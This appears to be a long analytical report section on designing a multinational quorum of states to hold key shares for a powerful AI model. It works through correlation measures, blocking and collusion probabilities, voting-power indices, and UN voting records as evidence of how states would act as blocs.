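Suppose the panel of n states consists of blocs with sizes b₁, b₂ and so on, where members of the same bloc always decide alike, different blocs decide independently, and all states refuse equally often. Every entry in the table of correlations is then 0 or 1, so squaring the entries doesn't change them. They add up to Σbₖ², because each bloc forms a bₖ × bₖ square of ones. Kish's number and the participation ratio therefore both equal n²/Σbₖ², which is the bloc formula, 1/Σ(bₖ/n)².

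*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) gives the simplest example, in which four variables form two perfectly correlated pairs and the effective number is 2.

When blocs differ in size, the average cluster size in Kish's formula has to give larger clusters more weight, as Gabler and colleagues' derivation shows. For a panel with one bloc of six and six single states, the weighted average is 42/12 = 3.5, so the effective number is 12/3.5 = 3.4. Survey researchers often use the unweighted average instead, which is 12/7 for these seven clusters and would wrongly give an effective number of 7.

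The measures give different numbers when blocs are imperfect or oppose each other, and they can differ greatly. Suppose a panel has two blocs of six states, each bloc always votes together, and the two always oppose each other. Exactly six states refuse every request, so the number of refusals has zero variance and Kish's number is infinite. The participation ratio is 1, because a single pattern explains all the variation in the states' decisions, and the bloc formula still gives 2. This panel would never unlock anything under an 8-of-12 rule, because only six states ever approve, yet it scores better on Kish's formula than twelve independent states. A high Kish number may therefore reflect hostility instead of independence when the panel includes rivals.

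### Three groupings of the example panel

The earlier evidence leaves two large doubts about the panel. One is whether the United States belongs with its five allies, and the other is whether the remaining six states form a bloc at all. Three groupings cover most of that ground:

- **One allied bloc:** the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada and Japan act as one, while China, Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates decide separately.
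- **Two voting blocs:** the same six allies form one bloc and the other six states form another.
- **The United States apart:** the five allies form a bloc without the United States, and the other six states form another.

The table gives their effective numbers, first for perfect blocs and then for looser ones with invented correlations of 0.8 inside blocs and 0.1 between all other pairs.

| Grouping | Perfect, independent blocs (all three formulas) | Looser blocs, Kish | Looser blocs, participation ratio |
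|---|---|---|---|
| One allied bloc, six single states | 144/42 = 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Two voting blocs of six | 144/72 = 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| United States apart, blocs of five and six | 144/62 = 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Moving the United States out of the allied bloc raises the effective number of key-holders only from 2.0 to 2.3, while splitting up the other bloc (China, Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) raises it to 3.4. For this panel, then, whether those six states act together matters more than whether the United States has split from its allies. Unfortunately, the evidence on whether the six act together is also the weakest.

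All these memberships are assumptions, and a designer should check them against the votes. Of the six states outside the allied bloc, Macon and colleagues consistently grouped only China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates together. If those four alone form the second bloc, the bloc sizes are 6, 4, 1 and 1, and the effective number is 2.7. *Data compression for fast dimension reduction and clustering of high-dimensional discrete data* gives some evidence that such groups can last. The study grouped countries without using the dates of the votes, but the members of each group still tended to vote alike year by year.

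A simple test of whether the assumed blocs are real is to compare the average correlation inside them with the average between them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, did this for 21 AI judges. Judges built on the same family of models had an average correlation of 0.53, while those from different families had 0.34. The families are real blocs by this test, but the larger problem is the correlation between families. Even with one judge from each of an unlimited number of families, a correlation of 0.34 would cap the effective number of judges at 2.9.

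Plausible groupings can also fail the test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) predicted that AI judges from the same family would share more errors than judges from different families. The prediction held on one set of questions, by 0.19, but on another set judges from different families shared more errors, by 0.08. States might likewise form a bloc on development aid but not on arms control, so the designer should repeat the comparison with the votes that most resemble a decision about a key.

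### What each number is good for

Kish's number is useful for judging how much evidence a count of consents provides, and whether another member would add much. It suits panels whose correlations are mostly positive. The participation ratio is better at detecting rival camps, because opposition lowers it just as agreement does. But it makes weak correlations look nearly harmless, and in a large panel many weak correlations can matter a lot. The bloc formula is the easiest to explain to governments and to check by hand. But somebody has to decide which states belong to which bloc, and the formula treats a bloc that usually agrees as if it always did.

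None of the effective numbers is enough to estimate how likely a quorum is to fail, because that also depends on how often each state refuses and how many refusals it takes to block a request. Similarly, the UN Statistics Division notes that a survey's design effect applies to a particular estimate, not to the survey as a whole.

Even the refusal rates and all the pairwise correlations together do not determine the chance that every state refuses. Suppose three states each refuse half of all requests, and every pair is uncorrelated. All three formulas give 3 if we treat each state as its own bloc. If the states are fully independent, they all refuse together one time in eight. If the third state instead refuses exactly when the first two make the same choice, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three refuse one time in four. If the third refuses exactly when the first two differ, the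 pairs are again uncorrelated, but all three never refuse together. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, study the general problem, looking for the tightest limits on the chance that at least k events occur when we know only that each pair is independent.

To go further, a designer has to assume a full model of how the states decide together. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* describes several, including one in which the refusal rate itself varies from case to case and one in which each refusal makes the next more likely. These models can have the same average refusal rate and pairwise correlation but imply different chances of five refusals.

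Hossain and colleagues constructed a case in which the effective number of AI judges rose while their majority decisions became less reliable. They changed the reference answers on some questions so that a group of judges with a shared bias would be wrong together. With 20% of the answers changed, the correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A custody panel could have the same problem if a small group of dependent states departed from the rest only on the most important requests.

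The numbers also don't separate harmful correlation from shared knowledge. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews work on groups that vote on a question with a right answer. A very large group can still get the answer right if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. But if everybody relies on the same few sources, the group can be no more reliable than those sources. Twelve governments that all relied on one intelligence agency's assessment of a model would have a low effective number, even if none took orders from another. Whether that correlation is harmful depends on how good the assessment is.

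### How errors in ρ carry through

Kish's formula is most sensitive where correlations are low:

| ρ (12 states) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kish | 12.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Participation ratio | 12.0 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 more than halves Kish's number, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers it by less than half a state. The panels that look most independent therefore have the least certain scores. If the plausible range for ρ is 0.2 to 0.4, the designer can put both ends into the formula and report 2.2 to 3.8. A ρ of 0.3 gives 2.8, below the midpoint of 3.0, because the formula isn't linear.

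Sampling error alone can produce a range this wide for a single pair. Two states that agree on 65% of 90 balanced yes-or-no votes have an estimated correlation of 0.3. The standard error is five percentage points for the agreement rate and twice that, 0.10, for the correlation, so a 95% range runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. With only 18 votes on arms control, the range is about −0.1 to 0.7. The average over all 66 pairs is more precise, but not 66 times as informative, because every pair uses the same votes.

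Resampling accounts for that overlap. Kohli redrew the 1,000 questions at random 10,000 times, recalculated the effective number each time, and got a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, with the same nine judges throughout. A designer could resample resolutions in the same way, keeping all the votes on one subject together so that a dozen resolutions about one war don't count as a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

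Measurement error and small samples distort the participation ratio in opposite directions. Del Giudice notes that measurement error weakens correlations and so raises the effective number, which would make a panel look safer than it is. Small samples lower the effective number, because the ratio uses squared correlations, and positive and negative chance correlations can't cancel out once squared. With only 18 votes as data, twelve fully independent states would have a ratio of about 7 instead of 12. Hossain and colleagues reduce this problem by shrinking their estimated correlations towards zero before using them.

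Assumptions can matter more than any of these errors. Suppose the panel's states are 1.4 units apart on average, which gives an average ρ of 0.3 when cutpoints run from −2 to 2. If cutpoints run from −2.5 to 2.5 instead, the same positions give 0.44, and Kish's number falls from 2.8 to 2.1. Errors of 0.15 in two states' positions, about the difference between one re-estimate and another, change that pair's ρ by only about 0.1. Such errors also partly cancel across the panel, whereas a mistaken range shifts every pair's ρ in the same direction. More votes would not correct a mistaken range, so the designer has to repeat the calculation with different ranges and leanings and use the full spread of results in later calculations.

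## How far blocs shrink blocking and colluding coalitions

The effective number of key-holders measures how much independence a panel has lost. To measure how much easier it becomes to misuse the quorum, a designer also needs the two thresholds. On the example panel, any five states can block an action and any eight can collude. The designer can do a quick check by treating each bloc as a single actor and counting how many actors it takes to reach each threshold. A slower but more realistic method is to assume that states act together only some of the time, and calculate how often five or eight of them would do so.

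### Counting each bloc as one actor

Stellar is a payment network whose computers approve transactions by quorum. Florian, Henningsen and colleagues (2020), in *The Sum of Its Parts*, wrote software that finds every minimal group of computers able to halt such a network. When all the computers follow the same m-of-n rule, each of these groups has n − m + 1 members, as on a custody panel. Since one organisation may run several computers, they then merged those with the same owner, and they note that merging by country or internet provider reveals other threats. In a snapshot from November 2020, one cloud hosting company could halt Stellar by itself. Twelve governments that stored their key shares with one cloud company would have the same weakness, however much they disagreed.

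Florian and colleagues merged the computers only after finding the groups, and the order matters for a custody panel too. The quorum remains eight shares, whoever controls them. If a designer first replaced the panel with seven actors (the six allies as one bloc, plus six single states) and then applied the two-thirds rule to those seven, collusion would appear to take five actors. It would really take three, because the bloc has six shares and needs only two of the single states to reach eight.

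The table gives this count for the three groupings from the previous section. It also gives the chance of blocking if each bloc or single state has a one-in-five chance of refusing a proper request, and the chance of collusion if each has a one-in-five chance of joining an improper release.

| Grouping | Fewest actors to block | Fewest actors to collude | Chance of blocking | Chance of collusion |
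|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate states | 5 | 8 | 7.3% | 0.06% |
| One allied bloc, six single states | 1 | 3 | 20.1% | 6.9% |
| Two voting blocs of six | 1 | 2 | 36% | 4% |
| United States apart, blocs of five and six | 1 | 2 | 36% | 4% |

In all three groupings, one bloc can block alone, whether or not the United States is grouped with its allies and whether or not the six states outside the alliance form a bloc. The result is less secure if the United States stands apart, because the allied bloc then drops from six members to five, the minimum needed to block. If one of those five, such as France, dissented, the bloc could no longer block alone.

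Collusion is more likely with one allied bloc (6.9%) than with two voting blocs (4%), even though it takes at least three actors in the first case and only two in the second. The allied bloc can complete the quorum with any two of the six single states, which gives 15 possible pairs, while the two voting blocs can collude only with each other. A designer should therefore list all the minimal coalitions, as Florian and colleagues' software does, and not just report the size of the smallest.

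When the United States stands apart, its share never affects the outcome, although it has the same formal right to refuse as everyone else. The other two blocs have eleven shares between them, more than the quorum of eight, while either bloc together with the United States has at most seven.

On a panel of twelve, a bloc of six can collude alone if the quorum is six or lower and block alone if it is seven or higher, so no quorum prevents both. A bloc of five can do neither if the quorum is six or seven. In general, a quorum that prevents both exists only if the bloc has fewer than half of the shares. In Forethought's plan for nine founding states, the Five Eyes partners would hold five of the nine shares, so if they acted as one, they could either block or collude alone at any quorum.

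### Ties that hold only sometimes

Merging assumes that the members of a bloc always act together. Jaggard, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *20,000 In League Under the Sea*, studied a case where they might not. The Tor network hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a chain of relays. A government that can watch both ends of a connection may be able to match the traffic and identify the user. Mutual legal assistance treaties, under which states help with each other's criminal investigations, could also let a government use what its partners see.

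The researchers combined real countries into three imaginary states and measured how many Tor connections each could watch. The largest, made up of Australia, Spain, Guatemala, Japan and Singapore, could watch both ends of 1.9% of connections alone. With its 48 treaty partners, the figure rose to 66% if each partner passed on the connections it could watch alone, and to 74% if the partners also supplied the missing end of connections where the imaginary state could see only one. For the smallest of the three, full cooperation raised the figure only to 0.6%. The number of partners therefore matters less than what they can contribute. On a custody panel, the useful contribution is the key share that completes a threshold.

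Jaggard and colleagues also tested unreliable treaties by giving each partner a 50% chance of cooperating. Over 10,000 trials, the largest state's median reach fell from 74% to 32%, but a tenth of the trials gave less than 13% and another tenth more than 72%. The average strength of the ties was the same throughout, so the wide range came from which partners happened to cooperate. Jaggard and colleagues left out partners of partners because a state has less direct influence over them, which is another reason not to merge Japan with Brazil.

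Merging also treats ties as mutual, though some run in only one direction. In an example from Florian and colleagues, most of the seven computers in a network can tolerate two failures, but one particular failure stops the whole network. A second computer depends on the first and a third depends on both, so all three fail, and the other four then fall short of their own thresholds.

Conditional promises between governments could have the same effect. Suppose Canada consents only if the United States does, Britain only if both of them do, and Germany and Japan only if at least two of those three do. If the United States refuses, all five refuse, which is enough to block. If Canada refuses, so do Britain, Germany and Japan, but four refusals aren't enough. If Japan refuses, the others are unaffected. A designer who merged all five into one bloc would see that they can block together, but would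 miss that only a refusal by the United States can make all five refuse.

### Partial correlation

For most panels, a more realistic assumption is that states sometimes act together. The beta-binomial distribution models this by letting the chance that a state acts vary between requests. This chance might be 2% for every state on a routine request and 60% on a contentious one. Once the chance for a given request is fixed, states decide independently, but their decisions are correlated across requests because every state's chance is higher on the same requests.

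The model draws that chance from a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. If p is the average chance that a state acts and ρ is the pairwise correlation,

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, a is 0.467 and b is 1.867. To find the chance that none of the twelve states acts, we take them in turn. The probability that the first does not act is b/(a + b) = 0.8. If it doesn't, that is a sign the request is an easy one, so the probability rises to (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) = 0.86 for the second state, 0.89 for the third, and so on up to 0.965 for the twelfth. Multiplying all twelve probabilities gives a 37.0% chance that none acts, compared with 0.8¹², or 6.9%, for independent states.

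The other probabilities follow from this one. If P(k) is the chance that exactly k of the twelve act, then

P(k + 1) = P(k) × (12 − k)/(k + 1) × (a + k)/(b + 11 − k).

For example, P(1) is 37.0% × 12 × 0.467/12.867, or 16.1%. Repeating the step up to k = 12 gives the second row below.

| States acting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5–7 | 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 6.9% | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 0.06% |
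| Correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 37.0% | 16.1% | 11.0% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 13.0% | 8.0% |

Each state still acts one time in five, so the average is 2.4 states in both rows. Correlation makes the extremes more common. The chance that five or more states act, which is the sum of the last two columns, rises from 7.3% to 21.0%. The chance that eight or more act rises from 0.06% to 8.0%.

A single state holding the whole key would refuse a proper request 20% of the time, so a twelve-member panel with a correlation of 0.3 is slightly worse than a single key-holder at letting proper requests through. The panel still gives some protection against improper releases, agreeing to one 8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single key-holder. But correlation multiplies the risk of collusion by nearly 140 and the risk of blocking by less than three. Eight independent states would almost never act together by chance,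 so even a small tendency to act together accounts for nearly all of the risk of collusion.

A single effective number can't describe both changes. Kish's formula gives 2.8 for this panel, which suggests comparing it with three independent states under a two-of-three rule. Any two of those states can block or collude, so both risks are 10.4%. That is about half the real panel's risk of blocking, but more than its risk of collusion. No other effective number would match both risks, because the comparison panel's risks depend on its thresholds as well as its size.

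Estimates of ρ are rough, so a designer should look at a range:

| ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more act | 7.3% | 15.3% | 19.1% | 21.0% | 22.0% | 22.3% | 20% |
| Eight or more act | 0.06% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 13.1% | 20% |

A correlation of only 0.1 doubles the risk of blocking, but beyond 0.2 that risk hardly changes. The risk of collusion keeps rising, so an error in ρ matters much more for collusion. For a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.4, the designer could report a blocking risk of about 20% with some confidence, but a collusion risk of anywhere from 5% to 11%. Both risks also depend on the invented one-in-five chance, which the designer can't estimate from voting records.

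### The same correlation can give different risks

The beta-binomial model is only one way to produce a correlation of 0.3. Suppose instead that all twelve states make the same decision on 30% of requests, perhaps because a crisis or a powerful patron leaves them no real choice, and decide independently on the rest. In that 30%, all twelve act with probability 0.2 and otherwise all stay out.

Two given states then both act with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.088. Independent states would do so with probability 0.04, so the covariance is 0.048. Dividing by the variance of a single decision, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives a correlation of 0.3, exactly as before. But the chances of reaching the thresholds are different:

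- **Five or more:** 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 7.3% = 11.1%, instead of 21.0%.
- **Eight or more:** 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.06% = 6.0%, instead of 8.0%.

The two models also differ on how much a higher quorum helps. If the panel raises its quorum from eight to ten to make collusion harder, the chance of collusion falls from 8.0% to 3.1% in the beta-binomial model. In the model where the states sometimes act as one, it stays at 6.0%, because when they collude they nearly always do so unanimously. In both models, the higher quorum lets three states block, and they would do so on 36% or 37% of proper requests. Before raising a quorum, a designer therefore needs to know whether the states generally lean the same way or are occasionally all moved at once by a single event, which a table of pairwise correlations can't show.

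Real blocs can widen the gap between blocking risk and collusion risk. Two perfect blocs of six have an average correlation of 0.45 across the panel's 66 pairs. At that correlation, the beta-binomial model gives a blocking risk of about 22% and a collusion risk of about 12%. Treating each bloc as a single actor gave 36% and 4%.

If each of twelve states acts 20% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the chance that five or more act can be anywhere from 4.6% to 44.6%, and the chance that eight or more act can be anywhere from zero to 20.7%. Blocking, which takes five states, is most likely if 55.4% of the time no state acts, 42.2% of the time exactly five act, and 2.4% of the time all twelve act. It is least likely if states tend to refuse in groups of four, one too few to block. No plausible panel would behave in either way, but the limits show that the beta-binomial answer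 comes largely from the model and only a little from the correlation.

Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proved a related result about simple-majority juries in which all jurors are equally likely to be right and every pair of votes has the same correlation. For a jury of any size, there are patterns of voting in which the pairwise correlation doesn't affect the chance of a correct verdict, because the way larger groups of jurors vote together cancels out its effect.

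A designer can also examine larger groups directly. For each past resolution that resembles a request to the panel, the designer counts how many of the twelve states did not vote yes, then compares the distribution of these counts with the two models. If the counts are spread out, with many sixes and sevens, the beta-binomial model fits better. If most counts are close to the average but a few are near twelve, the model with occasional common action fits better. This test needs votes from many years, because a single year has too few on arms control.

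### The quorum at which correlation stops mattering

Correlation can make a threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on how high the threshold is. *Optimal jury design for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2011) showed that a jury has a correlation-robust quota, a number of votes at which correlation doesn't affect the chance of a correct verdict. Positive correlation makes a correct verdict more likely if the law requires more votes than this, and less likely if it requires fewer. The result assumes that all jurors are equally likely to be right and that all pairs are equally correlated.

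To see why, pick any two states on the custody panel and suppose the other ten decide independently. A positive correlation between the two makes it more likely that both act or that neither does, and less likely that exactly one does. Let m be the number needed to reach some threshold. There are two situations in which this shift matters:

- If m − 2 of the other ten act, the threshold needs both of the pair. Correlation helps to reach it.
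- If m − 1 of the other ten act, the threshold needs only one of the pair. Correlation makes it harder to reach, because it raises the chance that neither acts.

The two effects are equal and opposite, so the net effect depends on which situation is more common. Blocking takes five states (m = 5). If each state acts one time in five, exactly three of the other ten act 20.1% of the time and exactly four act 8.8% of the time, so correlation makes blocking more likely. If three states were enough to block, correlation would make blocking slightly less likely, because exactly one other state acting (26.8%) is less common than exactly two (30.2%).

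Adding up this effect over all pairs, with no further dependence among groups of three or more, puts the turning point at

m* = 1 + (n − 1)p.

For twelve states with p = 0.2, m* is 3.2, close to the average of 2.4 states that act on each request. The panel's thresholds of five and eight are both above m*, so correlation makes both failures more likely. Correlation makes unusually large groups more common, and only such a group can reach a threshold well above the average.

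A custody panel can't solve the problem by basing its quorum on m*. With a quorum of ten, three states are enough to block. That is just below 3.2, so correlation no longer increases the risk of blocking, which falls in the beta-binomial model from 44% at ρ = 0 to 36% at ρ = 0.3. But both figures are far too high for a panel that is supposed to approve proper requests. Kaniovski and Zaigraev found the same weakness in juries, which may be less accurate under the correlation-robust quota than under simple majority rule. Correlation would reduce the risk of collusion only if the quorum were three or lower, which would defeat the purpose of splitting the key.

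The turning point also depends on p. If each state refused 40% of requests instead of 20%, m* would be 5.4, and correlation would make five refusals less likely. So a designer who doesn't know the refusal rate may not know whether correlation raises or lowers the risk of blocking.

The formula for m* works best at low correlations. With p = 0.2 and twelve states, there must be dependence beyond pairs if ρ is above one-sixth, because otherwise the probability that exactly three states act would be negative. At ρ = 0.3, the designer therefore has to assume some form of dependence among larger groups. In the beta-binomial model, no single turning point holds for all values of ρ. As ρ rises, the risk of five refusals climbs to about 22%, then falls back to 20% when all the states always agree.

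### Why voting-power indices overstate a key-holder's influence

A government invited to join a panel will probably ask how much influence its share would give it. Voting-power indices are the standard way to measure this. One of them, the Banzhaf index, measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome if every member votes by coin toss. On the example panel, a state's consent is decisive when exactly seven of the other eleven states consent. This happens in 330 of the 2,048 possible combinations of those eleven states' votes, so the index is 16.1%.

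Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption against election results. If voters decided independently, individual differences would average out, and the typical percentage margin would shrink in proportion to n⁻⁰·⁵, where n is the number of voters. A state with a hundred times as many voters would have a tenth of the margin. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent for state margins was −0.16, which means a hundredfold increase in voters only about halves the margin. Results from Congress, state legislatures and European national elections also fit a constant margin much better than the predicted decline.

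The researchers then checked whether shared swings in opinion explained the failure. They took the presidential votes in the country's 435 congressional districts, removed the national swing from each election, and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states, which also removed the regional and state swings. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts. Real voters depart from the model because the same recessions and scandals move many of them at once, just as a war or an intelligence report might move several governments.

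The mistake affects how institutions share out votes. The coin-toss model implies that a fair assembly would give each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population, but Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population itself are roughly fair. A custody panel that gave larger states extra shares would face the same choice, and a formula that assumed independence would give them too few.

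On a panel of governments, correlation also reduces each member's chance of being decisive. If states consent half the time with a correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial model gives an 8.9% chance that exactly seven of the other eleven consent. The Banzhaf index, which assumes independent decisions, is nearly twice as high at 16.1%. States that tend to agree produce lopsided outcomes more often, and in those outcomes no single share makes a difference.

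Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, found the same tendency by simulating every possible voting game with up to six players. When votes were positively correlated, both the Banzhaf index and the main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, tended to overestimate the members' power. The Shapley–Shubik index was usually more accurate, including for the European Union's Council of Ministers.

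The example panel helps explain why. If members consent one after another in random order, the Shapley–Shubik index is how often a given member completes the quorum. With twelve equal members, this is one time in twelve, or 8.3%, which is close to the 8.9% from the correlated model. The two are close because the index gives the same answer as a beta-binomial model in which the chance of consent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which implies a pairwise correlation of one-third. The index therefore has a substantial correlation built into it, although its formula seems to contain no information about the members' alignment, and it will mislead if the real correlation is very different.

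Kaniovski and Das suggest that the Banzhaf index may be ideal for designing constitutions, and that the Shapley–Shubik index is better for analysing how power is distributed once an institution exists. The usual argument is that a constitution should treat all members alike and not build in the political alignments of the day. Gelman and colleagues agree that rules should ignore passing alignments, but reply that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Their reply seems stronger for key custody, because the designer knows which governments would hold the shares, and some of them have been allies for more than seventy years. Even if the rules give every state one equal share, a risk estimate that ignores those alliances would probably overstate members' protection.

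## Whether General Assembly votes predict decisions about a key

For most pairs of states, General Assembly votes are the only plentiful evidence of how closely their decisions about a key would be correlated. Using them assumes that governments which vote alike would also make the same choice about their key shares. Nobody can check this directly, because no group of states has yet held the key to a powerful AI model. It can be checked indirectly against cases where governments voted on a question and then had to make a related decision, and cases where a powerful state changed sides and others had to choose whether to follow.

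### What votes have predicted

The main argument for using votes is that they give a designer decades of evidence on each of the panel's 66 pairs, while treaties and sanctions provide none for many pairs. Researchers have also linked votes to aid, development loans and military disputes, but several of the links to aid and lending disappeared when other researchers changed the similarity score or filled in missing votes. Even a solid link to American aid would show only how the United States treats a state that votes with it, not whether two such states act together.

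*Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (Wessel and Deen, 2026), a study for the Dutch think tank the Clingendael Institute, allows a closer test. It lists how every UN member voted on eleven resolutions supporting Ukraine between March 2022 and December 2025, and which states signed the communiqué of the June 2024 peace summit at Bürgenstock, Switzerland. The communiqué reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and built on two of the resolutions, so governments faced similar questions when they voted and when they decided whether to sign.

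On 11 July 2024, about a month after the summit, 99 states voted for a resolution on the safety of Ukraine's nuclear plants. Of those, 87 signed the communiqué, and the other 12 had not attended the summit. Among the other 94 UN members, only Liberia and Somalia signed, and both had missed the vote. Across all 193, the correlation between voting yes and signing is 0.86.

The last vote on the list before the summit, in February 2023, predicts signing less well, and the correlation falls to 0.56. In that vote, 141 states supported a resolution urging Russia to withdraw. They included all 89 eventual signatories but also 52 states that never signed, so a yes vote was a poor guide to whether a state would sign.

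On the example panel, eight states voted yes in February 2023, exactly the quorum, but only six signed. Brazil and the United Arab Emirates voted yes in 2023 and sent delegations to Bürgenstock but declined to sign, so a designer relying on the 2023 vote would have wrongly expected them to sign. They abstained in July 2024, after the summit. The close match between the July vote and the signatures suggests that governments were consistent over a short period, while the vote taken 16 months before the summit predicted much less. Signing a communiqué also commits a government to fairly little, and a few governments signed some time after the summit.

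### When a vote has consequences

Most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, but a key-holder that withholds its share might lose access to a valuable model or face retaliation from the states that wanted it. Wessel and Deen warn that a vote for Ukraine does not indicate whether a state will send money or weapons.

The Ukraine votes give some idea of how much the stakes matter. In March 2022, 140 states voted for a resolution telling Russia to stop its offensive. Two weeks later, only 93 voted to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, which had an immediate practical effect. In October, 143 states called on Russia to give up the occupied territories, but in November only 94 supported a resolution saying that it should pay reparations. Support fell by about a third each time, although neither of the later resolutions required anything of the states that voted for it.

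Votes on easy texts therefore probably overstate how many states would act, but it is less clear that they overstate correlation. Brazil and the UAE dropped out together on both occasions, and China moved from abstaining to voting no on both. If acting would hurt several key-holders at once, they may all refuse even when they disagree about the request.

Wessel and Deen find many cases where a state's vote on Ukraine reflected what it stood to lose. India buys Russian oil, and Turkey gets about a third of its gas from Russia. Brazil turned to Canada for fertiliser after the invasion but still relies partly on Russian fertiliser and diesel. States that depend on the same supplier have a shared reason not to offend it, but this affects their votes only when the supplier cares about the resolution. A designer should therefore check who supplies each key-holder with energy, arms and computing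 power, as well as how it votes.

### Votes in exchange for aid

Aid influences some General Assembly votes. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that American aid increased voting with the United States. The effect came mainly from grants and general budget support, which governments value most because grants need no repayment and budget support is easy to redirect. The study found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors.

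Democracies support the United States more on votes that Washington considers important than on other votes. In *Democracy and Multilateralism*, Carter and Stone (2015) attribute this difference to American use of aid as leverage rather than to shared liberal values, the obvious explanation. The evidence on aid is mixed, however. Häge and Hug tested whether votes affect aid, instead of whether aid affects votes, and found very little effect.

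If the United States buys only the votes it cares about, an average over all votes will hide its influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state agrees with the United States on 28 of 80 ordinary votes and on 9 of 10 important ones, where Washington applies pressure. Its overall agreement is 37 out of 90, or 41%, about the same as India's in 2024, but its agreement on the important votes is 90%. A designer can look for such influence by calculating agreement separately for the votes that the State Department lists as important.

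The bias could also run the other way. A government may sell its vote because the vote doesn't matter to it, yet demand far more for a key share or refuse to sell one. But the patron would also have a stronger reason to pay for a key share. Which effect is larger depends on how badly the government needs what the patron offers, so vote-buying is a bigger concern for a panel with poor or heavily indebted members than for the twelve in the example.

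### Empty seats

A state that is absent avoids taking a public position. Researchers usually treat absences as missing data, but for a key-holder, failing to respond has the same effect as refusing.

Georgia's record on Ukraine shows how the treatment of absences can change measured alignment. Georgia voted yes on the first eight resolutions, was absent in February 2025 when the United States voted no, and voted yes on the next two. If a designer counts the absence as a refusal, Georgia matches the United States on all eleven votes and Germany on ten. The usual method drops the absence, which removes the only vote that could distinguish the two relationships, and Georgia then matches both countries on ten votes out of ten.

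Not every absence is strategic. Venezuela missed all eleven votes, but for at least part of that time it had lost its right to vote because it owed the UN money. Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan also missed all eleven. Wessel and Deen note that Kiribati, Dominica and South Sudan have missed more than half of all Assembly votes since they joined, which may reflect small delegations as much as caution. Burkina Faso was absent from the first seven votes on Ukraine and then voted no on the last four. A designer could check whether a state that missed a contested vote took part in routine votes the same day. If it did, its absence was probably deliberate.

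No member of the example panel missed any of the eleven votes, so this problem would affect that panel very little. It would matter more for a panel with many small states.

### Group discipline and shared preferences

States in a group may vote alike because they want the same things or because the group has agreed on a position. In *Preferences or Blocs?*, Hug and Lukács examined this question for the UN Human Rights Council. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from votes alone, since both predict the same result. Comparing how the same states vote when their group has a position and when it doesn't could help.

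The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) makes such a comparison possible. All UN members sit on the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Of the first eight recorded votes on the list, from November 2025, six were on texts proposed by the Group of 77 and China or on amendments the EU wanted to make to those texts. India, Brazil, South Africa and the UAE belong to the Group of 77, and China works with it. These five states have taken no comparable common position on the war in Ukraine.

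| Average agreement | Eleven Ukraine votes, 2022–25 | Eight committee votes, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Canada, France, Germany and Japan with each other | 100% | 85% |
| China, India, Brazil, South Africa and UAE with each other | 60% | 100% |
| United States with the five allies | 91% | 30% |

(These figures count only identical votes as agreement, and they leave out Russia as a party to the war.)

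China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the UAE voted together on development but split on Ukraine. Some of their unity on development must come from shared interests, since they have argued for decades that world trade and finance favour rich countries. But states can also be expected to vote for texts their own group has written, as EU members did. All 27 voted for the EU's amendment on trade, but a day earlier, on a Group of 77 text condemning economic coercion, 21 abstained and six voted no.

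How well a group's votes predict its members' custody decisions depends on whether the group would adopt a position on the key. The EU plausibly could, because it has procedures for agreeing on a common foreign policy. The Group of 77 has no obvious way to instruct its members on unlocking an AI model, so identical votes by India and the UAE on external debt are weak evidence that they would withhold their key shares together.

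The same eight votes also show that an effective number calculated from votes on one subject can be badly distorted. If abstentions count as refusals, the six states outside the allied bloc, including Russia, voted yes exactly when the United States did not, so the correlation between the United States and each of them is −1. Across all 66 pairs the average correlation is only 0.07, so Kish's formula gives 6.8 effective key-holders, although the panel has split into two opposed camps. The participation ratio gives 1.6.

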